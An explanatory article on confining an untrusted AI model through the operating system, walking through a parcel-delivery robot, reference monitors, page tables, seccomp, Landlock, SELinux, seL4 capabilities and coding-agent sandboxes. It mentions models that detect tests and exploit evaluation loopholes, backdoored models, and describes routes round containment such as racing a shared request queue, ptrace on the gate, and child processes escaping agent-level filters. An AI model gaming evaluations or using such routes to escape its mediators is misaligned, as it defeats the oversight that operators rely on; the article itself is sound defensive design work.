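# Isolating an untrusted AI model from devices through the operating system

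## The model, the device and the mediator between them

An operating system is the software that shares a computer's processor, memory and attached devices among the programs running on it, and it can also keep a program away from those devices. When the program is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, engineers can use this to limit what the model can do without first understanding how it works. The model can reach a motor, a network card or a payment service only by sending a request to other software, which can deny it. Engineers who rely on this arrangement treat the model as a black box, meaning that they can observe its inputs and outputs but do not rely on its internal reasoning to argue that the system is safe.

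### Why constrain a model from outside

Isolating a model from devices would be less necessary if people could predict its behaviour from its weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine its output, but they can do only a little of this. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave the weights of small networks to two frontier language models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Both models translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into ordinary code that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions the researchers tried. But Astra had written that network itself, much as a programmer writes a program, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero. Ordinary training doesn't produce networks like that. When given networks that the researchers had trained to play three games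 of their own invention, Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed the rules. In all 10 runs of another test, it picked out a small language model that the researchers had poisoned during training, but it never found the trigger or described the bad behaviour.

Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, instead trained a language model to answer questions about other networks' raw weights. It caught 94% of the networks with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off), but also flagged 20% of the clean ones. Those networks had about 2,000 parameters each. Mickens, Radway and Netravali (2025), in *Guillotine*, give opacity as the motive for isolating models and cite large open models including BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, about 88 million times as many.

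Testing a model before release is not enough. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until deployment. The report also calls the behaviour of general-purpose models "often difficult to predict, even for developers", as quoted in Computer Weekly.

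A model's effects are easier to control than its reasons. A model produces numbers in memory, which cause motion only when a program copies them into the electronics that drive a motor. Whoever controls that copying controls the motion, regardless of what produced the numbers or how large the model was. This argument assumes that every effect worth worrying about passes through such a point, and some do not.

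### A delivery robot and its parts

One example is a small robot that carries parcels along pavements at walking pace, with one computer on board. A camera films the way ahead, and a radio links the robot to its operator's office. The model runs as a process, which is a running program together with the memory the operating system has allotted it. Ten times a second, the model process reads the latest camera frame and outputs a request for the wheels, made up of a speed and a steering angle, each a 16-bit number. An actuator is a device or service that turns a program's output into an effect in the world, such as the robot's motor or a payment system that sends money at a program's request.

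Two more programs stand between the model process and the motor. The command gate compares each request with fixed rules, such as a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, then passes it on, changes it or refuses it. The motor driver is a device driver, which is software that turns a general instruction into the exact settings that one make of motor controller accepts. The model process may use the radio only by asking the gate to send the operator one of eight status codes, such as "delivered" or "blocked".

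The kernel, the core of the operating system, stops the model process from bypassing the gate. It runs with full control of the processor. A process can do arithmetic in its own memory unaided, but to open a file, send a message or reach a device it has to make a system call, a request to the kernel. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes the kernel as authorising requests from subjects (users, processes) to perform operations (read, write) on objects (files, network connections). The policy states which combinations of subject, operation and object the machine's owner permits. The robot's policy fits into a small table, with a dash wherever the kernel should refuse.

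| Subject | Camera frames | Request queue | Gate's rules | Motor driver | Motor controller | Radio driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model process | read | write | – | – | – | – |
| Command gate | – | read | read | send command | – | send status code |
| Motor driver | – | – | – | – | read, write | – |

The kernel enforces this table but does not check the values that the model process writes into the queue, so it would allow a request for 90 kilometres an hour. The gate checks whether that speed is acceptable. This kind of isolation needs both, because the model could bypass the gate if the kernel did not enforce the table, and any number the model wrote would reach the motor if the gate did not check it.

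The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the policy. On the robot, it includes the processor, the kernel, the gate with its rules, the two drivers in the table, and whatever installs updates to any of these. These parts are called "trusted" because security depends on them, whether or not they deserve that trust. The model is not part of the base, and keeping it out is the purpose of the design.

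An honest list of the components a system's security depends on, called its trusted computing base, tends to be long. *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for AI agents (models that call software tools in a loop to reach a goal), includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system, and even the human operator when approving an action. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also includes the model's weights, yet it tells operators to treat the model as a black box and an untrusted generator of code. These positions are hard to reconcile, because if bad weights can break the policy, then the policy depends on something nobody can inspect, and the mediator has failed to isolate the model.

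### What makes a mediator worth trusting

The standard answer is a reference monitor, a mediator that checks every reference a program makes to other programs, data or devices against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson (1972) proposed it in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it needed to stop a user with legitimate access from taking over the machine. Anderson represents the list as a matrix like the robot's, borrowed from Graham and Denning, with input and output devices among its columns. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements, and the robot example shows what goes wrong without each.

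- It must be tamper-proof. If the model process can write to the gate's rule file, it can raise the speed limit to any figure, and the gate will then approve dangerous commands while working exactly as designed.
- Every access must go through it. Suppose a technician leaves open a diagnostic port that accepts motor commands directly. The gate may be flawless, and it makes no difference to a command that arrives by the port.
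- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. A gate buried in several hundred thousand lines of navigation code might well be correct, but nobody would be in a position to know. (For a few small kernels the analysis now takes the form of a mathematical proof.)

Anderson's example of a real system that failed all of these requirements was GCOS III, the operating system on a Honeywell HIS 635. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory. But a program had to call the supervisor, the privileged part of the system, to read or write a device, and most of the supervisor ran in a state in which the hardware suspended that check. The check therefore did not cover every access. Even if the supervisor is counted as the mediator, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several exercises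 in breaking into GCOS III had succeeded.

Anderson argued that even hard testing could not replace the third requirement. If a team of testers fails to break into a system, its security is still unknown, because another team might find what they missed.

Popular AI agents still repeat old security mistakes. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare the model to an untrusted user and the agent's runtime to a kernel, and they use this comparison to examine four popular agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). In all four, the code that controls access to files runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming input, so an attacker who subverts the input processing already has the same privileges as the access control. Agents of this kind also keep safety instructions in text files that the model reads.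 Pirch and colleagues observe that only the model applies these instructions, so later text can override them. A written instruction is therefore a very weak reference monitor, because its enforcement depends on the component it is meant to restrain. *AgentKernel* (2026) makes the broader complaint that most agents have no layer comparable to the process isolation and mandatory access control that developed around ordinary applications.

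According to Anderson, even a reference monitor that meets all its requirements does not provide correct identification of users, physical protection of the equipment, protected communications or working hardware. For the robot, physical protection is the most worrying of these, because it operates all day on a public pavement where anyone with a screwdriver can reach the motor cable.

### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

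A footnote in the companion volume, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), lists three goals an attacker may have, which are to acquire information, to modify it, or to deny the system's services to its legitimate users. Defenders now call their corresponding goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. A mechanism that secures one of these may do nothing for another.

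Integrity means that the model cannot change what it should not. On the robot, this covers the gate's rules and the physical state of the wheels. Write controls provide most of this protection. The model process has no permission to write to the rules or the motor controller, and the gate checks the values that the process sends by the permitted route.

Confidentiality means that the model cannot pass on information it is not allowed to share. The camera records faces, front doors and people keying in entry codes, and the model needs these images to steer. A speed limit does not stop the model from leaking what they show. The defender must account for every path by which information could leave the model process, including paths nobody built for communication. Even when the model can only choose among eight status codes, each code it sends can carry three bits.

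Availability means that the model cannot stop others from working. It does not include the model doing its own job, since an operating system cannot make an idle model deliver a parcel. Without breaking any rule in the table, the model process could flood the request queue or use so much processor time that the gate no longer handles the operator's stop command. Only limits on time, memory and queue length help with that.

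The aims can also conflict. The gate protects integrity by blocking commands, which brings the robot to a halt. Stopping is fine on a pavement but dangerous on a tram line, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the robot does when no acceptable command arrives.

### How hostile a model to assume

A mediator that withstands one kind of model may fail against another, so anyone who claims isolation should state what the model might do. It is useful to distinguish four grades of possible model behavior.

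A faulty model makes mistakes unrelated to the protection around it. For example, it might mistake a shadow for a kerb and request a sharp turn.

A steered model follows someone else's instructions, which reach it through its input, such as a printed sign held up to the camera. *Agent libOS* assumes an adversary who may control files, retrieved documents and tool results, and who may lead the model into several actions that each look reasonable but are dangerous together. *SoK* advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. Mediation does not stop a model from being steered. *Agent libOS* controls which operations a changed plan can carry out, but does not claim to stop untrusted text from changing the plan.

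A sabotaged model contains a planted behaviour that stays inactive until a trigger appears. Until then, the model behaves normally and passes its tests. Kabra and colleagues cite work on cryptographic backdoors that no efficient method can activate from outside, so testing cannot defend against backdoors of this kind.

The highest grade is a model that searches for flaws the designers overlooked, by sending malformed requests and varying their timing. Anderson describes human users probing a system the same way, with nonsensical parameters and unexpected interruptions.

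Protections that stop a faulty model may not stop one that searches for flaws. Anderson rejects the inference that an operating system which protects itself from buggy programs must also be secure, though he notes that it was tempting. For example, the robot's motion request has 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible requests. If exactly one of them crashes the gate, a faulty model sending ten random requests a second would take about 13.6 years on average to hit it, while a model that had read the gate's source code could send it on the first try.

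The grades describe the requests that a mediator must withstand, whether or not a model wants anything. Anderson likewise chose the term "malicious user" partly to avoid arguing about motives, because the defence has to be the same for a foreign agent and a disgruntled employee. He also observed that an attacker who can write programs has far more means of attack than one who can only submit queries, though restricting the attacker to queries does not remove the threat. The robot's model is usually limited like the second attacker, since it only emits numbers, but a bug in the software that runs it could let it take over the whole process with carefully chosen numbers. It is therefore safer to assume that the process may execute any instruction the kernel allows it to.

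### How the idea reached AI

AI researchers took up these tools some decades after the Air Force did. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) considered how to test artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as capable as people across most tasks, while keeping it contained. Their example is a system trained to get a high score at Super Mario Brothers, which exploits bugs in the game, then in the console software, and ends up running code on the host computer. Earlier proposals had included restricting such a system to a few multiple-choice answers, but they doubted competitive projects would accept that limit. They turned instead to ordinary computer security and its principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the rights its task needs. Their container would block unintended channels, protect the logs, keep experiments apart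 and restore the hardware to a clean state after each test. They judged no existing sandbox or virtual machine sufficient alone and recommended layering several.

The following year, the same group sorted containment measures by how burdensome they are in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017). "Light" containment covers firewalls and software sandboxes that a laboratory would readily adopt, "heavy" containment covers measures such as allowing only a few shuffled yes-or-no answers, and "medium" containment falls between them. They searched a public vulnerability database and found critical flaws from the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at. They were especially worried about drivers for graphics processors, which combine a complicated interface with low-level access to the hardware. They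 called containment "not a long-term solution" and wanted it used for testing until researchers had built inherently safe systems. They were writing about laboratories, where it is possible to let almost nothing out. A delivery robot could not do its job under such limits, so its gate has to let most requests through.

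## How a kernel confines a process

The kernel and the processor together stop the model process from bypassing the command gate. This is easiest to see by tracing one forbidden action, a direct write to the motor controller, to the point where it fails.

### A forbidden write to the motor

A motor controller has a few registers, small storage cells that set the motor's speed and direction. On the robot, as on most computers, these registers are memory-mapped, which means the hardware gives them physical addresses, as if they were ordinary memory, and sends the device whatever a program writes to those addresses. Suppose the speed register has the physical address 1,073,750,032. Any program that could write to that address could turn the wheels without going through the gate.

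The processor has two main modes. Code in kernel mode can use all the hardware, while code in user mode can't execute the instructions that reconfigure the machine. In *The seL4 Microkernel*, an introduction to a very small kernel called seL4, Heiser (2025) explains that applications run only in user mode.

A program in user mode also uses only virtual addresses, which the processor translates to physical addresses with a page table, a list that the kernel keeps for each process. The table maps memory in blocks called pages, typically of 4,096 bytes. The speed register, at physical address 1,073,750,032, is 16 bytes into physical page 262,146 (262,146 × 4,096 + 16 = 1,073,750,032). An entry in the motor driver's page table maps one of its virtual pages, say page 500, to that physical page and marks it as readable and writable. The driver can therefore set the speed by writing to virtual address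 2,048,016. The model process has a different page table, and no entry in it maps to physical page 262,146.

Suppose hostile code has taken over the model process and has the register's physical address. It tries to write to 1,073,750,032. The processor treats this number as a virtual address, looks for virtual page 262,146 in the model process's table and finds no entry. It abandons the write, switches to kernel mode and jumps to a routine that the kernel set when the machine started. This forced switch is called a trap. On Linux, the routine normally ends a process that has tried to access a page it isn't allowed to use. If the model process had a virtual page with that number, the write would change some of the process's own memory and the motor would not move.

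The hostile code can't add the missing entry, because the page table is stored in memory that the model process can't write to. It can't switch to another table either, because the instruction for doing so works only in kernel mode and causes another trap in user mode.

The process's only remaining option is to request access from the kernel through a system call. To make one, it puts the call's number and arguments into processor registers, then executes an instruction that deliberately causes a trap. The processor enters the kernel at a fixed point, so the process can't jump past the checks. Linux allows some privileged programs to map a device's registers into their own page tables, and the hostile code requests such a mapping for the motor controller. The kernel finds that the model process has no right to that device and returns an error code.

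The hardware stops the first two attempts if the kernel filled in the page tables correctly. Only the kernel's code stops the third, so one mistake in that code could give the model control of the motor. Page tables also restrict only the processor's reads and writes, so devices that can access memory directly need a separate check.

### Attacking the gate instead

The model could attack the gate, which has permission to command the motor, instead of the motor itself. Page tables keep the model's memory separate from the gate's by default, but the two processes have to communicate, and each way of communicating has its own risk.

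The robot's request queue is shared memory, meaning that the page tables of the model process and the gate both have an entry for the same physical page. The model process can write to this page and the gate can only read it. Once the kernel has set this up, requests pass without any system call, so the kernel doesn't check them. A carelessly written gate might read a speed of 1.2 metres per second, approve it, then read the queue again to forward the value to the motor driver. Between the two reads, the model can replace 1.2 with 25. To prevent this, the gate has to copy each request into its own memory, then check and forward the copy.

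Messages avoid this problem because the kernel copies them from sender to receiver. They also let the kernel decide which programs may contact which others. In seL4, Heiser explains, one program can call a function in another only at an entry point that the other has made available, and only if the caller holds a capability (a kind of access token) for that entry point.

Debugging interfaces are more dangerous. A debugger has to read and change the memory of the program it examines, and Linux provides the ptrace system call for this. The basic rule lets a process debug others that run under the same user account, though many distributions restrict this further. If the robot's builder ran the model and the gate under one account without such a restriction, the model could use ptrace to overwrite the gate's speed limit. This would not require changing the page tables, because the kernel would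 do the writing. Under the same account, the model could also send the gate a signal that ends it. Separate accounts prevent both and are among the easiest protections to set up.

### What a process can do without asking

A process can compute in its own memory without making system calls, so restricting those calls can limit what a model does with its results but not what it computes.

A process can usually also measure time. Many processors have a counter that programs can read in user mode, and Linux places clock data in each process's memory so programs can read the time without a system call. A process can also time its own work, and changes in its speed may reveal what other programs are doing. The kernel can disable some clocks, but a process with two threads (sequences of instructions that run side by side) can make a crude clock by having one thread count.

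### Filtering what a process may ask

Linux has several hundred system calls, and a typical program needs only a fraction of them. Each call is a way into kernel code that may contain a bug. The robot's model process gets its frames and sends its requests through shared memory, so it needs very few calls once it has started. Its builder can block the rest with seccomp, a Linux feature that runs a small filter program inside the kernel before each system call. A process can't remove a filter after installing it, and its child processes inherit it.

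A seccomp filter can inspect very little: the number of the system call and the values of its arguments (Kerrisk, 2023, *System Programming for Linux Containers*). An argument is often a pointer, the address in memory where the information is stored, and the filter can't follow it. This limit is deliberate, because if the filter looked up a file name in the process's memory, another thread could change the name after the check, as the model did with the speed in the queue. A filter can therefore stop a process from opening files altogether, but it can't select which files the process may open.

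Seccomp filters also have no memory of earlier calls, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "at most ten messages a second". *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (2023) observes that this restricts most policies to fixed lists of permitted calls. Since Linux 5.0, in 2019, a filter has been able to pass a call to another process for a decision, but the paper argues that switching between processes adds too much overhead and proposes a more capable filter inside the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", and recommends it as one tool for people who build sandboxes.

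Landlock, another Linux feature, can enforce some restrictions that seccomp can't. Its goal, according to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2021), is to restrict the ambient rights of a set of processes, which are the rights they have because of who runs them. It adds a layer to the system's existing access controls, so it can remove rights but never grant any. Landlock checks a request later than seccomp does, after the kernel has identified the file or connection the request refers to.

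| Request by the process | What a seccomp filter can do | What Landlock can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open a file | Refuse all opening of files | Allow chosen files and directories |
| Connect to another computer over TCP | Refuse all connections | Allow chosen port numbers |
| Send a signal to another process | Read the target's process number | Refuse targets outside the sandbox |
| Make an obscure system call | Refuse the call | Usually nothing |

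Landlock's protection depends on the version of Linux. The Linux kernel documentation's *Landlock* recommends a best-effort approach, in which a program checks which rights the kernel can restrict and restricts those. In the sample code, a program that finds Landlock unavailable prints a message and reports no failure. That is sensible for a photo viewer, but a robot's builder should probably prevent the model process from starting if Landlock is missing.

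### Why the filter must be outside the agent

In many AI agents, the agent's own program checks each command before running it. This works as long as that program carries out every action itself, but coding agents also start other programs, such as compilers and test runners, and write and run new ones.

Suppose an agent's program permits the command "run the tests" but forbids connecting to the internet. The model writes a test that opens a connection, then asks to run the tests. Because the command is permitted, the agent's program starts it as a child process. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that the agent's program then cannot see or control what the child does, and that attackers often reach a restricted tool through an approved one. The kernel can still restrict the child, because the child also needs system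 calls and the same limits apply to them.

Wiesen's *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* describes a prototype sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The prototype tried to block network access mainly through environment variables, which are settings that a program inherits from the one that started it. The variables directed traffic to a dead address, and much ordinary software followed them. But any program could ignore them and open a connection itself, so Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". A firewall rule against Codex's own program file wouldn't have helped either, because it wouldn't have covered the Git or Python processes that Codex started. The replacement runs commands under a separate user account and has Windows Firewall block all outbound traffic from that account. Its setup needs an administrator's approval, which OpenAI had wanted to avoid.

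### Processor time as a resource

A process that makes no system calls can still do damage by running forever. To regain control, the kernel sets a hardware timer before it lets a process run. When the time is up, the processor traps into the kernel, whatever the process is doing. A process in user mode can't turn the timer off.

The kernel then has to decide which thread runs next. In the version of seL4 for systems that mix critical and less critical programs, each thread has a budget of processor time and a period. According to Heiser, a thread can't exceed its budget in any period, however high its priority. For example, if the robot's model and gate share one processor core, the model could get 8 ms of every 10 ms and the gate the other 2 ms.

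The robot needs a new request every 100 ms, and the model gets 80 ms of processor time in that period, so it keeps up if it needs 70 ms to process a camera frame. If it goes into an endless loop, it loses the processor after 8 ms and the gate runs. If the model has the higher priority and the operator's stop command arrives just as the model's 8 ms begin, the gate starts 8 ms late. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot travels 12 mm in that time. The delay would double if the model could save its budget for the end of one period and use the next budget straight afterwards. Giving the gate the higher priority removes the wait, and the gate's own 2 ms limit stops it from taking the model's processor time.

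A less trusted program can even have the higher priority. In Heiser's example, a vehicle's control loop needs up to 3 ms in every 5 ms, and a network driver has to respond quickly. The driver may interrupt the control loop but gets only 3 microseconds in every 10, which is 30% of the processor. The control loop needs at most 60%, so it meets its deadline even if the driver misbehaves. An older approach in avionics gives each program a fixed slot in a repeating schedule. That isolates programs just as well, but network traffic might wait 5 ms, and no other program can use the time left over in a slot.

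A budget guarantees the gate 2 ms per period but doesn't control how the gate uses that time. If each check takes 0.1 ms, the gate can do 20 per period, and a model that queues thousands of requests can use up all of them. The gate should therefore look for stop commands first and accept at most one request from the model every 100 ms.

seL4 doesn't respond to the timer while it is executing most system calls, so the 2 ms are guaranteed only if every call is short. Heiser's group once calculated firm upper limits on the duration of every call on Arm v6 processors. The analysis doesn't cover newer processors because Arm stopped publishing the worst-case instruction times it requires, and Intel never published them. Companies usually measure the longest delay under heavy load and add a safety margin instead. Heiser considers this unsuitable for safety-critical systems, but a robot builder using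 a current Arm or Intel chip may have few alternatives.

### How much code has to be right

Every barrier described so far depends on the kernel, and kernels differ greatly in size. Linux is monolithic, meaning that its file systems, network software and device drivers all run in kernel mode along with the code that manages page tables. Heiser gives its size as about 20 million lines of code. A microkernel runs only what it must in kernel mode, chiefly memory protection, scheduling and communication between processes, and runs everything else as ordinary processes. The microkernel seL4 has about 10,000 lines.

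The robot's access table gives the motor driver access only to the motor controller. A microkernel can enforce this limit because the driver is a process with its own page table. In Linux, drivers usually run inside the kernel, where a faulty camera driver could write to the motor controller or to the gate's rules. SELinux adds stricter access rules to Linux but doesn't change this, because the same large kernel enforces those rules.

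In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimate that the 26 million lines of code they count in Linux contain about 13,000 bugs, assuming an optimistic rate of one bug per 2,000 lines. At the same rate, the much smaller seL4 kernel would have about five, and its developers have a mathematical proof that should exclude those.

These totals exaggerate the difference somewhat. Much of Linux is drivers for hardware that any one machine lacks, and the robot's builder can leave them out. Moving code out of the kernel also doesn't always move it out of the trusted computing base. The robot's motor driver can turn the wheels wherever it runs, so the builder has to trust it either way. The benefit comes from moving parts that don't control the wheels, such as the file system. Someone who takes over the file system on a microkernel gets only the files, whereas on Linux they get control of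 the whole machine.

Microkernels are slightly slower than conventional kernels. Biggs and colleagues count four switches between user and kernel mode and two between processes for each service request, compared with two mode switches in Linux. A round trip typically takes 500 to 800 processor cycles, less than a microsecond on modern hardware, which is negligible for a robot that sends ten requests a second. The extra development work is a much bigger drawback. seL4 comes without drivers, file systems or network software, and Heiser compares building directly on it to programming in assembly language.

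### Would a microkernel have prevented real attacks?

Biggs and colleagues tested the argument against Linux's record. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities that a public database rated as critical (at least 9 out of 10) in late 2017. For each one, they asked what would have happened on an imaginary operating system with all of Linux's functions built on seL4. They judged the effect on an imaginary, bug-free application that used the network, stored files and displayed output. Two of the researchers classified each case independently, and the third settled disagreements. They excluded three cases that had too little information, leaving 112.

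| Effect of the microkernel design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by the design alone | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated if the kernel is also proved correct | 12 | 11% |
| Reduced to the loss of one service | 19 | 17% |
| Reduced, but data could still leak or change | 43 | 38% |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% |

A microkernel design alone would have eliminated 29% of the cases and brought another 55% below critical severity. One of the eliminated cases was a bug in a driver for wireless peripherals that let a malicious network packet crash Linux and possibly run code with the kernel's full powers. On a microkernel, the same packet would have given the attacker control of only the driver, which could do little besides communicate over Wi-Fi.

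The cases where the design didn't help are more worrying for robots. One was a bug in a phone's touchscreen driver. The driver needed access to a bus, a set of wires shared by several chips, and an attacker could use that bus to replace the software that starts the phone and take control before the kernel loaded. A motor controller can also share a bus. If the robot's start-up software is reachable over the same bus, a process allowed to drive the motor could also replace the kernel.

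The percentages are weaker evidence than they look. The operating system in the study was hypothetical, so its own vulnerabilities couldn't be counted. A real one would have some in its services and in the messages between them. Biggs and colleagues also assumed an application designed to distrust those services, for example by encrypting its files, and they admit that most current applications aren't designed that way. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. The classifications also depended on the judgement of researchers who knew which answer favoured microkernels, and Heiser's group had developed seL4.

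The sample also poorly represents the bugs an AI model would exploit. Biggs and colleagues note that severity scores depend heavily on whether someone can exploit a bug remotely, so the critical list probably has too many network bugs. They argue that this makes their estimate conservative, because their application relies on the network. But a hostile model process is already running on the machine, and it would look for bugs that a local program can exploit, many of which score below 9 and were therefore excluded. I expect the result to point in the same direction for those bugs, because the same argument about drivers and page tables applies, but the percentage can't be taken from this study.

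### How one coding agent combines these controls

The robot's kernel can restrict the model process tightly because that process has only one job. A coding agent needs looser limits because it has to run whatever tools a programmer uses. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a sandbox for the shell commands that the model issues. The model runs on remote servers, so the local kernel confines only the commands.

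On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap starts each command with a restricted view of the file system. By default, the command and its child processes can write only to the project's directory, a temporary directory and any others the user has added. They can't change certain settings files even there, because a command that edited them might give itself more rights the next time. But they can read most files on the computer, including those that hold passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access.

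The kernel gives each command a separate set of network connections with no direct route out of the sandbox. The command can reach outside sites only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the name of each requested site against a list. The proxy doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so it relies on the name the command supplies, and Anthropic warns that a command may be able to disguise its real destination.

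An optional seccomp filter blocks Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to talk to each other. Seccomp can check a socket's type because the call that creates the socket takes the type as a plain number. Blocking these sockets matters because a command that can access the socket of Docker, a program that manages containers, effectively controls the whole machine.

Claude Code's default setup fails Anderson's requirement that every access go through the mediator. The sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and if a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Even when the sandbox is on, it doesn't cover the agent's built-in file tools or the helper programs the agent starts. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model can ask to run it again outside, which may not need human approval, depending on the settings. Users can disable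 these retries and make Claude Code refuse to start without a sandbox. For fully unattended work, Anthropic says the command sandbox isn't sufficient and advises putting the whole agent process inside a boundary, such as a container or a virtual machine.

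## Deciding which process may use which device

When hostile code in the model process asked to map the motor controller's registers, the kernel checked its record of rights and refused because the process had none for that device. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents such rights as a matrix, like the robot's access table. An operating system can store the matrix by column, as a list for each device of the processes that may use it, or by row, as a list for each process of the devices it may use. Both hold the same entries, but the choice affects who can change an entry, how to revoke a right, and how easily one program can trick another into misusing a right.

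### Three ways to record who may drive the motor

On Linux, a program reaches most devices by opening a device file, a name such as /dev/motor that stands for the device. The file has a permission list, which is part of a column of the matrix. The robot's builder could make the motor driver's user account the owner of the file, let the owner read and write, and give everyone else no access. When a process opens the file, the kernel checks the process's account against the list. The owner can change the list, and the superuser (the administrator's account) can change or ignore it. If the model takes over any program that runs under either account, it only has to open the file to reach the motor.

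SELinux adds a mandatory policy, meaning one that the file's owner can't override. It gives every process and every file a label called a type, and the kernel refuses any access that no rule allows. The motor needs one rule:

`allow motor_driver_t motor_device_t:chr_file { open read write map };`

This rule lets processes of the type motor_driver_t open, read, write and map device files of the type motor_device_t. The kernel checks the permission list first and then the policy, and both have to allow the request. As long as no rule mentions the model's type, the model process can't open the motor's file even if it becomes the superuser. Only a process that the policy permits to load a new policy can change the rules, and the builder can withhold that permission from every process that runs while the machine is on the pavement.

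A capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and grants specified rights over it. (Linux uses the same word for something different, portions of the superuser's power.) In the microkernel seL4, each process has tables of capabilities, which it can't edit as ordinary memory. *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel* (Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone) traces a request to send a message. The program supplies the hexadecimal number FA10, which is a position in its tables. The kernel uses FA to find an entry in the top table, which leads to another table, and 10 to find the capability there. It then checks that the capability includes the right to send. If it doesn't, the kernel drops the request or notifies another program, depending on the operation.

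The number is useless to any other process. If the model process tries FA10, the kernel looks in the model's tables, where that position may be empty. The kernel does not consider the user account. The model can get the motor driver's capability only if a process that holds it passes on a copy, which also requires a right.

### Taking a right back

Linux checks the permission list only when a program opens the device file. If the builder removes the driver's access, the driver's next attempt to open the file fails, but a driver that already has the file open can keep using it. SELinux also checks when a process reads or writes a file that it opened before the policy changed. That check doesn't stop this motor's driver, which mapped the registers into its page table when it started and so sets the speed without making any system call that SELinux could check. Under either system, the builder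 has to end the driver process to cut off its access to the motor.

The seL4 kernel records which capabilities derive from which. Elkaduwe and colleagues explain that a supervisor can therefore use one operation to remove every capability it gave to a group of processes. When the kernel deletes the capability for a page of device registers, it also deletes the matching page-table entry, so the driver's next write to that page causes a trap.

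Some capability systems let programs copy capabilities freely and keep no such record, which makes it hard to find every copy. *Capability Myths Demolished* nevertheless lists the idea that capabilities cannot be revoked as a myth. Heiser (2002), in lecture notes on the capability system EROS, describes one solution, in which a mediator gives the recipient a forwarding object instead of the original capability and later disables the forwarder to cut off access. He adds that nobody had published the overhead of forwarding. *Capstone* (2023), a proposed hardware design, includes capabilities that never overlap with any other, so they have no copies to find.

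Removing the driver's access does not itself stop the wheels, because the speed register may keep its last value. The builder should make sure that something stops the motor before the driver loses access.

### The confused deputy

A permission list gives a process ambient authority, so the rights of the account that runs it apply to every request, whether or not the request was meant to use them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this went wrong at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, (SYSX)FORT, recorded which language features customers used in a file called (SYSX)STAT, so the staff let the compiler write to any file in its directory, SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL.

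The compiler also let customers name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named (SYSX)BILL. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records, even though the customer had no right to write to that file and the compiler had no need to.

Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and no way to say which one it was using. The compiler could have rejected every name in SYSX, but some customer might have had legitimate access to a file there. It could have rejected only (SYSX)BILL, but there were other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever the staff added another. Tymshare introduced a system call that let the compiler choose one of its two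 authorities before opening a file. This fixed the compiler's problem, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some authorities had nothing to do with files. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

With capabilities, the compiler writes statistics using a capability it already holds for the statistics file, and writes debugging output using one the customer passes to it. The customer could damage the billing records only by passing a capability for them, and knowing the file's name doesn't provide one.

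The robot could have the same problem. Suppose its builder adds a logging service that runs as the superuser and saves messages to whatever file the caller names. The model process names the gate's rule file, and the service overwrites the speed limit. If callers had to pass a capability for the file instead, the model process could not make the service overwrite the rule file, because it would have no capability for that file.

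But capabilities prevent this confusion only when callers use them to identify the resource they want. If the gate accepted a device number from the model and looked up the matching capability in its own table, the model could choose a device it should never touch, and the gate would be a confused deputy again. Capabilities also can't stop a program from misusing a right that it needs. Hardy's compiler could still write nonsense to the statistics file. Similarly, the gate needs a capability for the motor driver, and it will pass on a dangerous command if its rules are too lax. A payment service may likewise carry out a harmful payment that the model was allowed to request.

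### What the model could ever obtain

The robot's access table shows what each process can do now. If processes can pass capabilities on, the model may later hold one that the builder never gave it. To check whether this can happen, the builder can draw a graph with a node for each process, device and piece of memory, and an arrow from each holder to each thing it has a capability for. The graph starts with an arrow for each permission in the access table, such as one from the command gate to the motor driver for the right to send commands.

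Lipton and Snyder (1977) analysed the take-grant model in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* sets out the model's four rules for changing such a graph. A process with a "take" right over a node can copy any capability that the node holds. A process with a "grant" right over a node can give that node copies of its own capabilities. Any process can create a new node and choose its own rights over that node, and any process can give up a right.

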